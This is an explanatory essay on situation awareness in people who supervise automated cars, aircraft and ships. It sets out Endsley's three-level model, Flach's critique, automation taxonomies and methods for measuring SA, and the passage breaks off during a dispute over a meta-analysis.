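# Situation awareness in people who supervise automated systems: Endsley's theory and Flach's critique

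## What is situation awareness, and why did automation make it a problem?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the idea to explain how pilots, drivers, ships' officers and control-room staff keep track of events or lose track of them. It is especially relevant to a job that automation has made common, in which a person watches a machine that nearly always works and must step in when it fails.

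This job is easy most of the time. Suppose a car can steer and hold its speed on a motorway, but needs a human correction once every 10,000 kilometres. (The figure is invented, but any small failure rate gives a similar result.) At 100 kilometres an hour, the driver watches for a hundred hours and then has perhaps a few seconds to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act. The car travels about 28 metres per second, so a driver who needs three seconds just to work out what the traffic is doing travels more than 80 metres before braking. The hundred hours of watching gave the driver no practice at any of this.

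Drivers already do a version of this supervisory job. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells car buyers that even the most advanced automation available still requires their "full engagement and undivided attention". This raises the question of whether people can stay that attentive when the car gives them so little to do.

### Where the term came from

In everyday words, situation awareness (SA) is "knowing what is going on around you" or "having the big picture". Stanton, Salmon and colleagues start from these two definitions in *State-of-Science*, a review of research on the topic. For example, a driver who wants to overtake sees brake lights on the lorry ahead and a van coming up fast in the outside lane, understands that both gaps are closing at once, and expects that in a few seconds there will be no room to pull out. What the driver sees, understands and expects is all part of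 SA. SA doesn't settle the outcome, because a driver might have it and still make a bad decision, or lack it and be lucky.

Stanton and colleagues find no universally accepted definition of situation awareness (SA) beyond the everyday sense. The best-known definition comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 described SA as perceiving the things around one, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Others describe it more loosely as a person's ability to become and stay coupled to a changing environment.

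The term "situation awareness" (SA) is older than the research on it and dates back to the First World War, when it referred to a skill that military aircrews needed. US Air Force fighter crews returning from Korea and Vietnam used it for whatever separated the pilots who won dogfights from those who lost them, and some called it the "ace factor". Winning usually meant reading the opponent's current move and guessing the next one a fraction of a second before the opponent could do the same. Pilots also connected SA to the ideas of the Air Force strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. SA covered the first two steps, and a pilot who lost it was "out of the loop".

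In the 1980s, engineers adopted the term "situation awareness" from pilots. The Douglas Aircraft Company and other manufacturers were replacing separate dials with screens that combined the readings of several instruments, and designers needed a term for the intended benefit to pilots. By 1983, the technical literature listed better situation awareness among the benefits of a prototype touch-screen navigation display.

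Accident researchers came to the same idea by studying crashes. Airliners were becoming more reliable and more automated, and investigators kept finding crashes in which little or nothing had broken. A trained crew had flown a working aircraft into a hillside, or had misunderstood which mode the autopilot was in. "Loss of situation awareness" was a convenient name for what had gone wrong, and it became one of the standard causes analysts gave for accidents they blamed on human error.

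After that the term spread quickly. Stanton and colleagues traced its frequency in English-language books and found that it was hardly used before 1988, when Endsley and David Woods, another pioneer of research on people and automation, each published early papers. Its use then rose steeply. Researchers have since applied the idea to railways, surgery, sport, process plants, the emergency services and military command, and papers on SA are among the most cited in the discipline.

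### What changes when a machine closes the loop

A driver steering without automation sees the car drift towards the edge of the lane, decides on a small correction, turns the wheel, and sees the car come back. The driver repeats this cycle throughout the journey. Engineers call it a closed control loop because the result of each action affects the choice of the next.

Controlling a machine by hand keeps a person informed almost as a by-product. Drivers have to look at the road to stay in their lane, and if their attention lapses, the car soon drifts or someone honks. Drivers also learn from their steering corrections. If they have to turn the wheel further and further to the left, they know the crosswind is getting stronger.

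Endsley's theory assumes that "humans typically operate in a closed-loop manner", but Stanton and colleagues object that much skilled behaviour happens before feedback arrives. An experienced driver on a familiar road works largely from expectation, takes in very little, and usually arrives safely. Manual control therefore does not guarantee a rich awareness of the situation, though it does make the driver likely to find out fairly soon when an expectation is wrong.

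In a car that steers itself within its lane, a camera finds the lane markings, a computer calculates the correction, and a motor turns the wheel. The camera then picks up the result, so the machine closes the steering loop without the driver. The driver works in a slower, outer loop of choosing a speed, switching the system on, watching it and stepping in. Human-factors researchers call this supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with the concept, developed it with William Ferrell in the 1960s while studying how people could operate robot arms at a distance, where signal delays made continuous hand control impractical. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened.

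Supervisors spend most of their time monitoring, although in principle they keep the interesting parts of the job. Monitoring affects awareness differently from controlling by hand. The driver can now look away and the car will stay in its lane, so lapses in attention do no harm until one has serious consequences. A crosswind can also pick up without the driver feeling it, because the motor applies the steering force needed to correct for it.

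Besides the road, the supervisor now also has to keep track of the machine: whether it is on, which mode it is in, and what it will therefore do next. Researchers call this mode awareness, and a person driving a simple vehicle by hand hardly needs it. The supervisor also tends to have to take over at a bad moment, because automation disengages when conditions exceed what it can handle, and those conditions are often hard for a person too.

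Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how badly a handover from automation to crew can go. Ice blocked the three tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it had no usable airspeed reading. Stanton and colleagues write that the crew did not know why the autopilot had disconnected, what control inputs would steady the aircraft, or that it had stalled and was falling fast. They had to work out the situation from scratch while flying the aircraft. If they had been flying by hand all along, they would still have lost their airspeed readings, but they would have known what the aircraft had been doing a moment earlier.

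### The current terms for cars and ships

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for automation in cars. It sorts automation into six levels according to how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system. It is published by SAE International, a professional association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries.

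| Level | SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Fallback when the automation cannot cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over |
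| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System, under set conditions only |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

Levels 2 and 3 create the supervisor's problem. Under partial automation (Level 2), the driver is still driving, even if their hands and feet are idle. SAE International (2021) writes on its public chart, "You must constantly supervise." In the full document, supervising involves monitoring the system, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. For example, a driver might notice in a bend that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead, and brake.

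Under conditional automation (Level 3) the person may stop watching the road. In exchange, SAE International expects a "fallback-ready user", someone in a fit state to drive who will respond promptly to an alert called a request to intervene, and also to any evident failure in the vehicle that calls for a takeover. The US regulator's plain-language version, NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, is "You drive, you monitor" for Level 2. For Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. (NHTSA's own name for Level 2 is "Additional Driver Assistance", which can confuse anyone reading the two side by side.)

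SAE International's levels describe the role that a system's designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops monitoring is neglecting that role but is still the driver in SAE's terms. So a car's level is a poor guide to how much the person in it knows about the road. The 2021 wording is still current. The British standards catalogue lists the technically equivalent international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review, and DIN, the German standards body, says work on a revision started in August 2023.

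In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships, and IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Older studies of autonomous shipping often refer to four "degrees of autonomy", a scale from IMO's earlier review of its regulations. The new code's definitions do not include this scale. They apply to each function separately, so different functions on one ship can fall under different definitions, and this can change during a voyage.

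IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) defines a function as autonomous when equipment can determine the control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. A function is under remote operation when someone operates it from outside the ship, at a place called a remote operations centre. "Control action" covers the whole control loop of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision. A ship's mode of operation describes whether it is currently autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board.

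Every ship keeps a human master who is responsible for it, on board or not. IMO also expects crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, much as SAE expects of the fallback-ready user at Level 3. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness before they assume control, but the provision doesn't specify how much time is ample. IMO defines situational awareness as perception of the surroundings and the ship's systems, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their future status. This is Endsley's 1988 definition with a few nautical additions, so an idea that began in aviation now applies to ships.

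### Endsley and Flach

Endsley trained as an industrial engineer and earned a doctorate from the University of Southern California in 1990. From 1997 to 2013 she ran SA Technologies, a company that designed displays and controls for pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators. She then became Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, the first woman and the first human-factors engineer in that post. John Flach is an experimental psychologist who spent much of his career at Wright State University. He takes the ecological approach, which studies perception and thought as a fit between a person and the demands of an environment. He also co-wrote a textbook that teaches control theory to psychologists.

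In 1995, Endsley and Flach both wrote for a special issue of the journal *Human Factors* on situation awareness. Endsley's "Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems" set out the three-level model that still dominates the field, and she also contributed a companion paper on measurement. Flach's paper was titled "Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution".

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge in a person's head that researchers can define, measure separately from performance, and design equipment to support. Flach accepts the phrase as a name for a real problem, but warns that the reasoning becomes circular when investigators cite it as the cause of an accident. He also argues that nobody can say what a person should be aware of without first describing the situation and the actions it allows.

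## How does Endsley's three-level model work?

In her 1995 paper, Endsley builds a theory around her 1988 definition of SA, turning its three parts into levels. Level 1 SA is perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", Level 2 SA is comprehending them, and Level 3 SA is projecting "their status in the near future". She tries to explain how people reach each level and why they sometimes fail to.

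A motorway example shows all three levels. A partially automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) behind a van. The van changes lane and reveals a stationary truck in the car's lane, 90 metres ahead.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

For Level 1 SA, the driver must perceive the truck and its distance, the vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, and the car's own speed. The driver must also notice whether the automation is still on and whether the dashboard shows that the automation has detected anything ahead.

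Level 2 SA means understanding what these facts mean for the person's goals. The truck isn't moving, it is in the way, and the car hasn't started to slow down, so the driver has to act. The same truck parked on the hard shoulder would matter much less. Endsley points out that a novice may perceive as much as an expert but understand far less.

Two experts can also perceive the same thing and understand it differently. In one case from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots and controllers, a three-engine airliner had just climbed to 41,000 feet when one engine failed. The crew asked to descend to 24,000 feet. The controller cleared them only to 37,000, because another aircraft was at 35,000, and kept refusing to let them go lower. The controller had often heard that this type of aircraft could "fly all day"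 on two engines, and took the request for a routine change of altitude. The crew knew that the aircraft could not stay that high on two engines and would descend with or without approval. Both sides knew the aircraft's position and altitude, but they had different understandings of how the engine failure would affect its flight.

Level 3 SA is projection. The driver expects the car to reach the truck in three seconds if nothing changes, and has some idea of what the van, the traffic behind and the automation will do in that time. Endsley ranks projection highest because it draws on the other two levels and gives a person time to choose an action. An experienced driver might even have anticipated an obstacle before the truck came into view, by wondering why the van was moving over.

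The order in that last example is unusual because the driver's guess about what is coming guides where they look. Critics have objected that the three levels form a one-way sequence inside one person's head. Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* attributes this criticism to misreadings of the model.

Awareness also takes time to build up. One glance at the truck gives its position, but the driver has to watch it for a moment to see whether it is moving. A driver who looks up just as the van pulls out therefore knows less about the situation than one who has been watching all along, even if both now have the same view.

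Which elements count depends on the job, so the definition doesn't specify them. A fighter pilot needs to know the positions of other aircraft, and a factory operator needs to know the backlog at each machine. Endsley thinks designers have to list the elements separately for each kind of work. The relevant region also grows and shrinks within one job. A pilot may care about every aircraft on the radar while planning a route, but about only two of them once a fight begins.

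### Knowing, deciding and doing

Endsley defines SA as a state of knowledge and calls the process of reaching it situation assessment. A driver does this by checking the mirrors, reading the dashboard and working out why the van moved. A driving instructor mostly wants to improve the process, for example by teaching people to look past the vehicle in front. An engineer comparing two dashboards also needs to find out what drivers knew after using each one.

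The definition also excludes general knowledge. Knowing that this road is wet counts as SA, but knowing that wet roads lengthen stopping distances does not.

Endsley also separates SA from the decision that follows it and from how well the person carries that decision out. She illustrates the difference between awareness and decision with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had confusing identification signals and no direct information about changes in the approaching aircraft's altitude. They believed it was hostile, so they followed their rule for hostile aircraft, which was to warn it off and fire if it kept coming. Endsley concludes that the error was in their SA, not their decision. This distinction is useful to designers because it suggests fixing the displays before rewriting the rule. But awareness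 and decision are harder to separate than the example suggests, because when a warship's crew expects an attack, judging an aircraft hostile largely commits them to firing at it.

Endsley's own evidence for the importance of SA further blurs the line between assessing a situation and deciding what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and rarely saw them compare options. Usually they recognised the kind of fire, and an appropriate action came to mind with the recognition. Endsley cites this work to show that experts put most of their effort into reading the situation and relatively little into choosing an action. If so, SA is the critical step, but it is also hard to say when a commander stops assessing and starts deciding. The separation is more useful as a tool for analysis than as a description of two events in the commander's mind.

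### What limits awareness

Endsley built her model from mental processes already described in decades of laboratory research on attention and memory, and she calls it a framework that brings this work together. Most of these processes therefore have good experimental support of their own, but in 1995 there was much less direct support for the claim that they combine as the model describes to produce SA.

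Perception begins before a person pays attention to anything. The senses register colour, movement and simple shapes across the whole scene at once, and whatever stands out most tends to attract attention. A driver will usually notice a van's flashing indicator quickly but may be slow to notice a stationary truck with no hazard lights, because at first almost the only change in the truck's image is its size.

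Attention comes next, and it is limited. People cope by sampling. A driver, for example, looks at the road, then the mirror, then the dashboard, and relies on memory for whatever they are not looking at. People misjudge how often things change, and they forget what they saw and when. Martin Fracker, a US Air Force researcher, found in an experiment that pilots divided a limited supply of attention according to how much each item contributed to the task. Better awareness of one thing can therefore reduce awareness of another.

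Whatever a person perceives then goes into working memory, the small store that holds information while the person uses it. Projection puts a particularly heavy load on this store, because the driver has to hold the present situation, the expected one, the rules for predicting the second from the first, and the actions that would suit the expected one. Fracker suggested that working memory was the main bottleneck for SA, and Endsley agrees that the load is severe for beginners and for anyone in an unfamiliar situation.

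### How experience helps

Experts get around the bottleneck by using stored knowledge. Psychologists call an organised body of this knowledge a schema (plural schemata). A mental model is a schema for a particular system, which lets a person explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. For example, a driver's mental model of cruise control might include the belief that it slows down for vehicles ahead. When the driver fills in the current details (it is on, set to 108, and has detected the van), the mental model becomes what Endsley calls a situation model, which she treats as the same thing as SA.

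To explain how people learn mental models, Endsley borrows an account from *Induction*, a 1986 book by the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues. Let *s* be the state of the world and *T*(*s*) the state that follows it. Nobody can keep all of *s* in mind, so a person has a sorting rule, *P*, which turns it into something simpler, such as "vehicle ahead in my lane". A second rule, *T′*, predicts what comes next in these simpler terms. The model is a good one when

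*T′*(*P*(*s*)) = *P*(*T*(*s*)).

A person simplifies the present and predicts from it, then waits to see what happens and simplifies that. If the prediction matches the simplified outcome, the mental model has left out only details that didn't matter.

When a prediction fails, the person has something to learn. Suppose a driver puts every car or truck in the lane in the category "vehicle ahead" and predicts that the cruise control will slow down for it. Many such systems respond well to moving vehicles but may miss stationary ones, particularly when the vehicle in front moves aside and reveals one. The driver could correct their mental model by splitting the category into moving and stopped vehicles, with a different prediction for each. But the prediction must first fail at least once, preferably where the failure does no harm. A driver who has followed moving traffic for a year has had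 a year of successful predictions, and so has no reason to split the category.

Holland and his colleagues also allow for defaults, general expectations that apply unless something triggers an exception. For example, a driver who assumes that vehicles on a motorway are moving doesn't have to check each one. Defaults let people handle new situations that are similar enough to ones they have met before.

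Either rule can also be uncertain. The driver may not be sure that the grey shape ahead is a truck (uncertainty in *P*) or that the car will brake for it (uncertainty in *T′*). Endsley counts the driver's level of confidence as an important aspect of SA, because people act on it. When the evidence is nearly balanced, one small cue can reverse the conclusion, so the driver may suddenly switch from ignoring the shape to braking hard.

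Some schemata have actions attached, which Endsley calls scripts. An experienced driver who recognises "stopped vehicle, lane closed off" need not work out that braking is the right response, because recognising the situation also brings the script to mind. The situation need not match the schema exactly, and the matching can be almost instantaneous. This is the main reason an expert can achieve Level 2 and Level 3 SA in a situation that a novice is still working through.

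With enough practice, parts of this process become automatic and take little attention or effort. Endsley thinks that people acting automatically may still be aware of the cues they respond to, even though they can't say how they got from the cue to the action. But they respond less well to anything new because of this automaticity. Someone who has driven the same road every day for years may drive straight past a new stop sign.

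### Goals, expectations and feedback

A person's current goal activates a particular mental model, directs their attention to the information relevant to that model, and shapes how they interpret it. A driver looking for an exit reads the signs and may hardly notice the make of the van in front. Psychologists call this top-down, or goal-driven, processing.

Goal-driven processing would be dangerous on its own. A driver looking for an exit also has to notice a truck unrelated to that goal, and then drop the goal to avoid a collision. This is bottom-up, or data-driven, processing, in which something in the environment changes the person's goal, and the new goal changes what the person looks for next. Endsley holds that good SA depends on alternating between goal-driven and data-driven processing. A driver who only reacted to events would keep looking at whatever had most recently caught their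 attention.

Expectations make perception faster. In experiments, people detect things more easily when they know in advance where they will appear, or what shape or colour they will have. But people also tend to interpret what they see as what they expected. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit because the crew had not set the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. They had been dealing with a change of runway, confusion about the taxi route and late weather information, and had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can stop an aircraft from climbing. When the aircraft failed to climb, they appear to have blamed windshear, which has similar symptoms and was the only one of the two problems on their minds.

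The last link in the model closes the control loop. After braking, the driver perceives the new gap to the truck. The driver can also learn things by acting that watching can't reveal. By lightly touching the brake pedal, the driver learns how much grip the road has. On many cars, this also switches off the cruise control, which changes what the driver needs to keep track of.

### Workload, stress and the machine itself

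Around this loop, the 1995 model places the conditions that help or hinder it. Some belong to the person and some to the equipment.

Stress includes physical conditions such as noise, heat and fatigue, as well as fear, time pressure and worry about one's job. A little stress can increase attention to what matters, but too much uses up attention. People then concentrate on a few central sources of information and neglect peripheral ones, an effect that Sheridan called "cognitive tunnel vision". They also tend to scan information in a more disorganised way and decide before they have looked at everything available. Concentrating on the most likely source of trouble can be reasonable when time is short, but in an emergency the fatal problem is often elsewhere.

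Heavy workload reduces SA in a similar way. But Endsley treats workload and SA as separate, because both can be high or both low at the same time. A busy air traffic controller may know exactly what is going on, while someone watching a car drive itself along an empty motorway may have almost nothing to do and very little idea of what is around them. Reducing a driver's workload therefore doesn't necessarily improve their SA.

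SA is also harder in complex systems, which have more components, more connections between them, and faster changes. How much harder depends on how complex the system seems to the operator. A good mental model makes a system seem much simpler, so most people can drive a car without thinking about its gearbox.

Finally, information can be lost before it reaches the person, whether at the sensor, in the computer, on the display or between the display and the person. In the motorway scene, the car's radar might detect the truck, but the software might discard the signal as a bridge or a road sign, so the dashboard would show a clear lane. Endsley has based both a method of measuring SA and a set of design principles on this account of where SA fails.

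### Finding out what an operator needs to know

Before designers can support SA, they need a list of what the operator must be aware of. Endsley produces this list through goal-directed task analysis, which she describes in *Determining SA Requirements* as an analysis of the goals a person must accomplish to do the job, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. Haffaci (2021), who applies the method to pilots, explains that it starts from what the pilot is trying to achieve, whereas ordinary task analysis studies what the pilot does.

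For a driver using partial automation, an invented fragment of the result might look like this:

- **Goal:** avoid a collision with anything in the lane ahead.
  - **Decision:** will the car deal with this obstacle, or must I?
    - **Level 1 SA:** position and speed of the obstacle; whether the automation is on; whether it has detected the obstacle.
    - **Level 2 SA:** whether this is a kind of obstacle the automation can handle; whether it is braking hard enough.
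    - **Level 3 SA:** where the car will be in a few seconds if the driver leaves it alone.

Most cars have a symbol to show that the automation is on, and many show a vehicle they have detected. Drivers can less easily tell from any dashboard whether the automation can handle a particular obstacle. The list helps designers notice this gap, but it doesn't cover how to display the missing information or whether they can even provide it.

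The interviews that produce such a tree are less systematic than the tree looks. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a thread on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society forum, Dulude (2024) reported finding no details in the literature on how to get from interview data to the hierarchy. Dulude asked whether to transcribe and code the interviews first or to draft a tree and revise it, and how to guard against bias from prior knowledge of the field. Endsley answered that she and her colleagues usually draft the goals from the first interview, together with observations and background knowledge, and fill in whatever decisions and requirements they can. Each further interview adds to the tree or rearranges it. Gaps in the draft show what to ask next, and because experts dwell on different goals, more interviews improve the coverage.

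Her reply didn't address the question about bias. Another practitioner, Guliz Tokadli, suggested reviewing the coded material with engineers from other disciplines and then with the system's main users. That seems wise, because otherwise the first expert's view of the job could shape the tree, leaving everyone else only to fill it in. Nasser-Dine complains more broadly that the method is generic and conceptual, and that the literature doesn't make clear how to carry it out. Two careful teams could presumably produce different lists for the same job, and each list would then become a standard for judging whether operators had good SA.

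### How awareness fails

Endsley sorts SA errors by the level at which the failure occurs. In 1996 she and Debra Jones applied this scheme to aviation in "Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation". They searched the ASRS database for reports containing the term "situational awareness", identified 262 SA errors in them, and assigned each error to a level and a type.

| Level | Type of error | Share of all errors |
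| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 SA | Not monitoring or observing available data | 35% |
| Level 1 SA | Data not available | 13% |
| Level 1 SA | Data hard to detect or distinguish | 11% |
| Level 1 SA | Misperceiving data | 9% |
| Level 1 SA | Forgetting data | 8% |
| Level 2 SA | Missing or incomplete mental model | 7% |
| Level 2 SA | Using the wrong mental model | 6% |
| Level 2 SA | Relying too much on default values | 5% |
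| Level 2 SA | Other | 2% |
| Level 3 SA | Projecting current trends too far | 1% |
| Level 3 SA | Other | 2% |

About 76% of the errors were therefore at Level 1 SA, 20% at Level 2 SA and 3% at Level 3 SA. In by far the largest group of errors, the information was already there but the pilot didn't look at it, and adding another display could make that worse.

There are several reasons to treat the percentages with caution. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, and the search found only reports that used a particular phrase. The analysts also relied on what people remembered and wrote down afterwards. Failing to see the altitude is easier for the person reporting to notice, and for an analyst to code, than a mistaken expectation. Because the levels build on each other, a pilot who never saw a reading could hardly have understood it or predicted anything from it. If analysts classify such a case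 by where it began, they count it only as a Level 1 SA error. The pilots were also highly trained and presumably had better mental models than most motorists have of their cruise control.

*Cognitive States Matter*, a paper on designing smart vehicles, cites the 76% figure in explaining how drivers' awareness fails, along with causes such as distraction, high workload and simple omission. The causes are plausible for drivers, but the figure comes from aviation, and the proportions are quite different in medicine. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applied Endsley's taxonomy to hospital incident reports and found an SA error in 81.5% of them. Perception errors occurred in 38% of the cases, comprehension errors in 31.5% and projection errors in 12%. Perception errors were still the most common, but they made up just under half of the SA errors, compared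 with three quarters in aviation. One possible reason is that an anaesthetist has to infer much of a patient's condition from indirect signs, which makes it easier to read the numbers correctly but misunderstand what they mean.

All three kinds of error can occur in the 90 metres between the car and the truck. Suppose that the driver is reading a message on the centre screen when the van moves aside. The truck is in plain view and the driver doesn't see it, which is a Level 1 SA error of the most common type. (A moment earlier the van was hiding the truck, so even a driver staring at the road would have lacked the data.)

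A driver who is looking ahead may see the truck at once but assume it is moving with the traffic, because vehicles on motorways nearly always are. This driver perceives the truck correctly but relies on a default assumption that is wrong for it, which is a Level 2 SA error.

Or the driver sees the truck, realises that it has stopped and that the car isn't braking, and decides to follow the van into the next lane. The gap there is big enough now, but a car in that lane is accelerating and will have closed it by the time the driver steers across. The driver has projected that the gap will stay the same, which is a Level 3 SA error. A driver who got all of this right could still press the accelerator instead of the brake, and Endsley would not count that as an error of situation awareness.

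## How is situation awareness measured, and does it predict performance?

Flach's charge of circularity applies when the only evidence that a driver had poor SA is the crash that poor SA is supposed to explain. One way to avoid this circularity is to measure SA separately, while people do the task, and then check whether those who score well also perform well. Researchers have been trying this since the late 1980s, but they still disagree about which measure to trust and how strongly the scores predict performance.

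### Stopping the simulation

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which needs a simulator. The researcher first does a goal-directed task analysis of the job and turns the resulting requirements into questions with checkable answers. While a participant does the job in the simulator, the researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict and blanks the displays. The participant answers a batch of questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. Afterwards the researcher marks the answers against the simulator's record of what was true at the freeze.

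Suppose the freeze comes one second after the van has moved aside, when the stopped truck is 60 metres ahead. The questions might include:

- **Level 1 SA:** How far ahead is the nearest vehicle in your lane? (60 metres.)
- **Level 2 SA:** Is the automation slowing the car enough to avoid it? (No.)
- **Level 3 SA:** If nobody touches the controls, when will you reach it? (In about two seconds.)

The researcher can check the first answer against the simulator's record, after deciding how many metres of error to allow, and the third by letting the simulation continue. The second is harder to score because somebody has to decide what counts as slowing enough.

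SAGAT has no standard set of questions. Researchers choose them using a task analysis, so Nasser-Dine's complaint that this analysis is vague also applies to SAGAT scores. If the questions don't cover the automation, a driver who wrongly believes the car is about to brake could get a perfect score.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, sets out the usual rules for running SAGAT. Participants should have three to five practice trials. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a trial, and later ones should follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last two minutes at most and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should avoid combining scores for the three levels into one.

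These rules suit jobs in which the situation develops over several minutes, such as air traffic control, but not the truck scene. If freezes come every four and a half minutes on average, the chance that one falls within any particular three seconds is about 1 in 90. A researcher who wants to know what drivers understand in those three seconds has to plan a freeze there. But the questions draw the driver's attention to the vehicle ahead, so when the simulation resumes, the researcher can no longer test what the driver would have done without them.

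Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised a more general version of this problem in 1995. They argued that stopping the simulation may disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure, and that the questions may remind people of things they would not otherwise have had in mind. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found 11 studies that had tested whether freezes do harm, and none of them found that SAGAT made performance or workload worse. It also found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the suspicion that SAGAT is a memory test. But people could perform just as well after a freeze and still know more than they did before it, so these results only partly answer Sarter and Woods's objection.

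### Live questions, self-ratings and eye movements

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays on and the task running. The operator can put a question off until a convenient moment and may look at anything while answering. Since most people can find the answer eventually, the main score is how long they take. The idea is that a well-informed operator either knows the answer or knows where to look for it.

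SPAM measures a kind of awareness that SAGAT misses, such as that of a driver who can't remember the car's speed but can read it off the dashboard in half a second. But operators put questions off until they are less busy, so SPAM tends to sample calm moments. A slow answer may also reflect a heavy workload or a preference for accuracy over speed. Endsley found that the questions had made performance or workload worse in six of the 15 SPAM studies that looked for such effects. And in the truck scene, asking the driver whether the vehicle ahead is moving would hint that it might not be.

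Researchers sometimes build similar questions, called real-time probes, into the scenario. For example, an actor playing a colleague might ask them over the radio. These probes interrupt the operator less obviously, but they still direct attention to whatever the question is about.

Self-ratings are much cheaper. The best-known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after the task. They rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded, and how much attention they had available. The usual formula is

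SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

Two drivers who understood the road equally well will therefore get different SART scores if one found it more demanding. Critics say this makes SART largely a measure of workload. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, give a reason to measure SA and workload separately. Their participants operated unmanned vehicles in a space-station inspection task. SA fell by about 20% as workload rose, but in 30% of participants SA was unrelated to either of the two workload measures.

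A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people don't know what they have missed. A driver who never saw a truck has no reason to feel unsure. SART scores did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM scores in most studies that compared them. They tend to rise with confidence, and hindsight can also affect them, since people who got through a task safely may conclude that they must have known what was going on.

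McGuinness's *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* describes a way to measure the gap between how aware operators feel and how aware they are. Operators judge statements about the situation true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. In one study comparing QUASA with SART, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. This single result suggests that self-ratings can badly mislead a designer who takes them as evidence that a new display works. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a guide for people who test military systems, advises against relying on surveys when SA is a critical part of what the system should provide.

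How aware supervisors feel is still worth measuring, because a supervisor who is wrong about the situation will probably look again if unsure, but has no reason to if confident.

Eye-tracking uses a camera to record continuously where the operator looks, without asking questions or interrupting the work. In the experiment reported in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, participants watched a set of dials and tried to detect when any of them crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials, much as in SAGAT. Their scores on this recall test were low and only weakly related to how many crossings they detected. How often each participant had glanced at the right dial during a crossing correlated with performance at *r* = 0.78 across participants (*r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship).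 For individual crossings, the correlation was 0.31.

The comparison somewhat favors eye-tracking, so its advantage is less clear than it looks. It is hard to detect a crossing without looking at the dial, so the gaze score is already close to a measure of performance. Writing down the state of every dial from memory is also harder than the job itself.

Eye-tracking also can't show whether a driver understood what they saw. In the truck scene, the camera would record the same glance from a driver who took the truck for moving traffic as from one who understood the danger. Gaze is therefore at best evidence of Level 1 SA (perception), and support for even that is mixed. In one review covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness*, only four of the ten studies that used eye-tracking alongside SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation between the two.

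### Endsley's meta-analysis

Because the measures of SA are imperfect, it helps to look at many studies together. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis pooled the results of 243 studies to compare how well SAGAT and SPAM detect differences in SA and predict performance.

She called the first property sensitivity, which is whether a measure detects a difference that researchers had good reason to expect, for example between novices and experts or between an old display and a new one. SAGAT did this in 94% of studies, real-time probes in 73%, and SPAM in 64%.

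The 94% comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the trial, a large enough sample, and separate analysis by question or level. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. But both figures rest on the assumption that the expected difference existed. If a new display doesn't improve pilots' situation awareness, a measure that shows no difference is correct but is counted as a failure.

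Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well, and the link looked strong. The average correlation with performance was about 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM, and 0.53 for questions asked only at the end of a trial. The overall average across the three was 0.46.

### The dispute over filtering

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined the papers behind those correlations. There were 46 of them, far fewer than the 243 studies in the whole review, and 38 reported results in a usable form. Bakdash and colleagues objected that Endsley had averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so.

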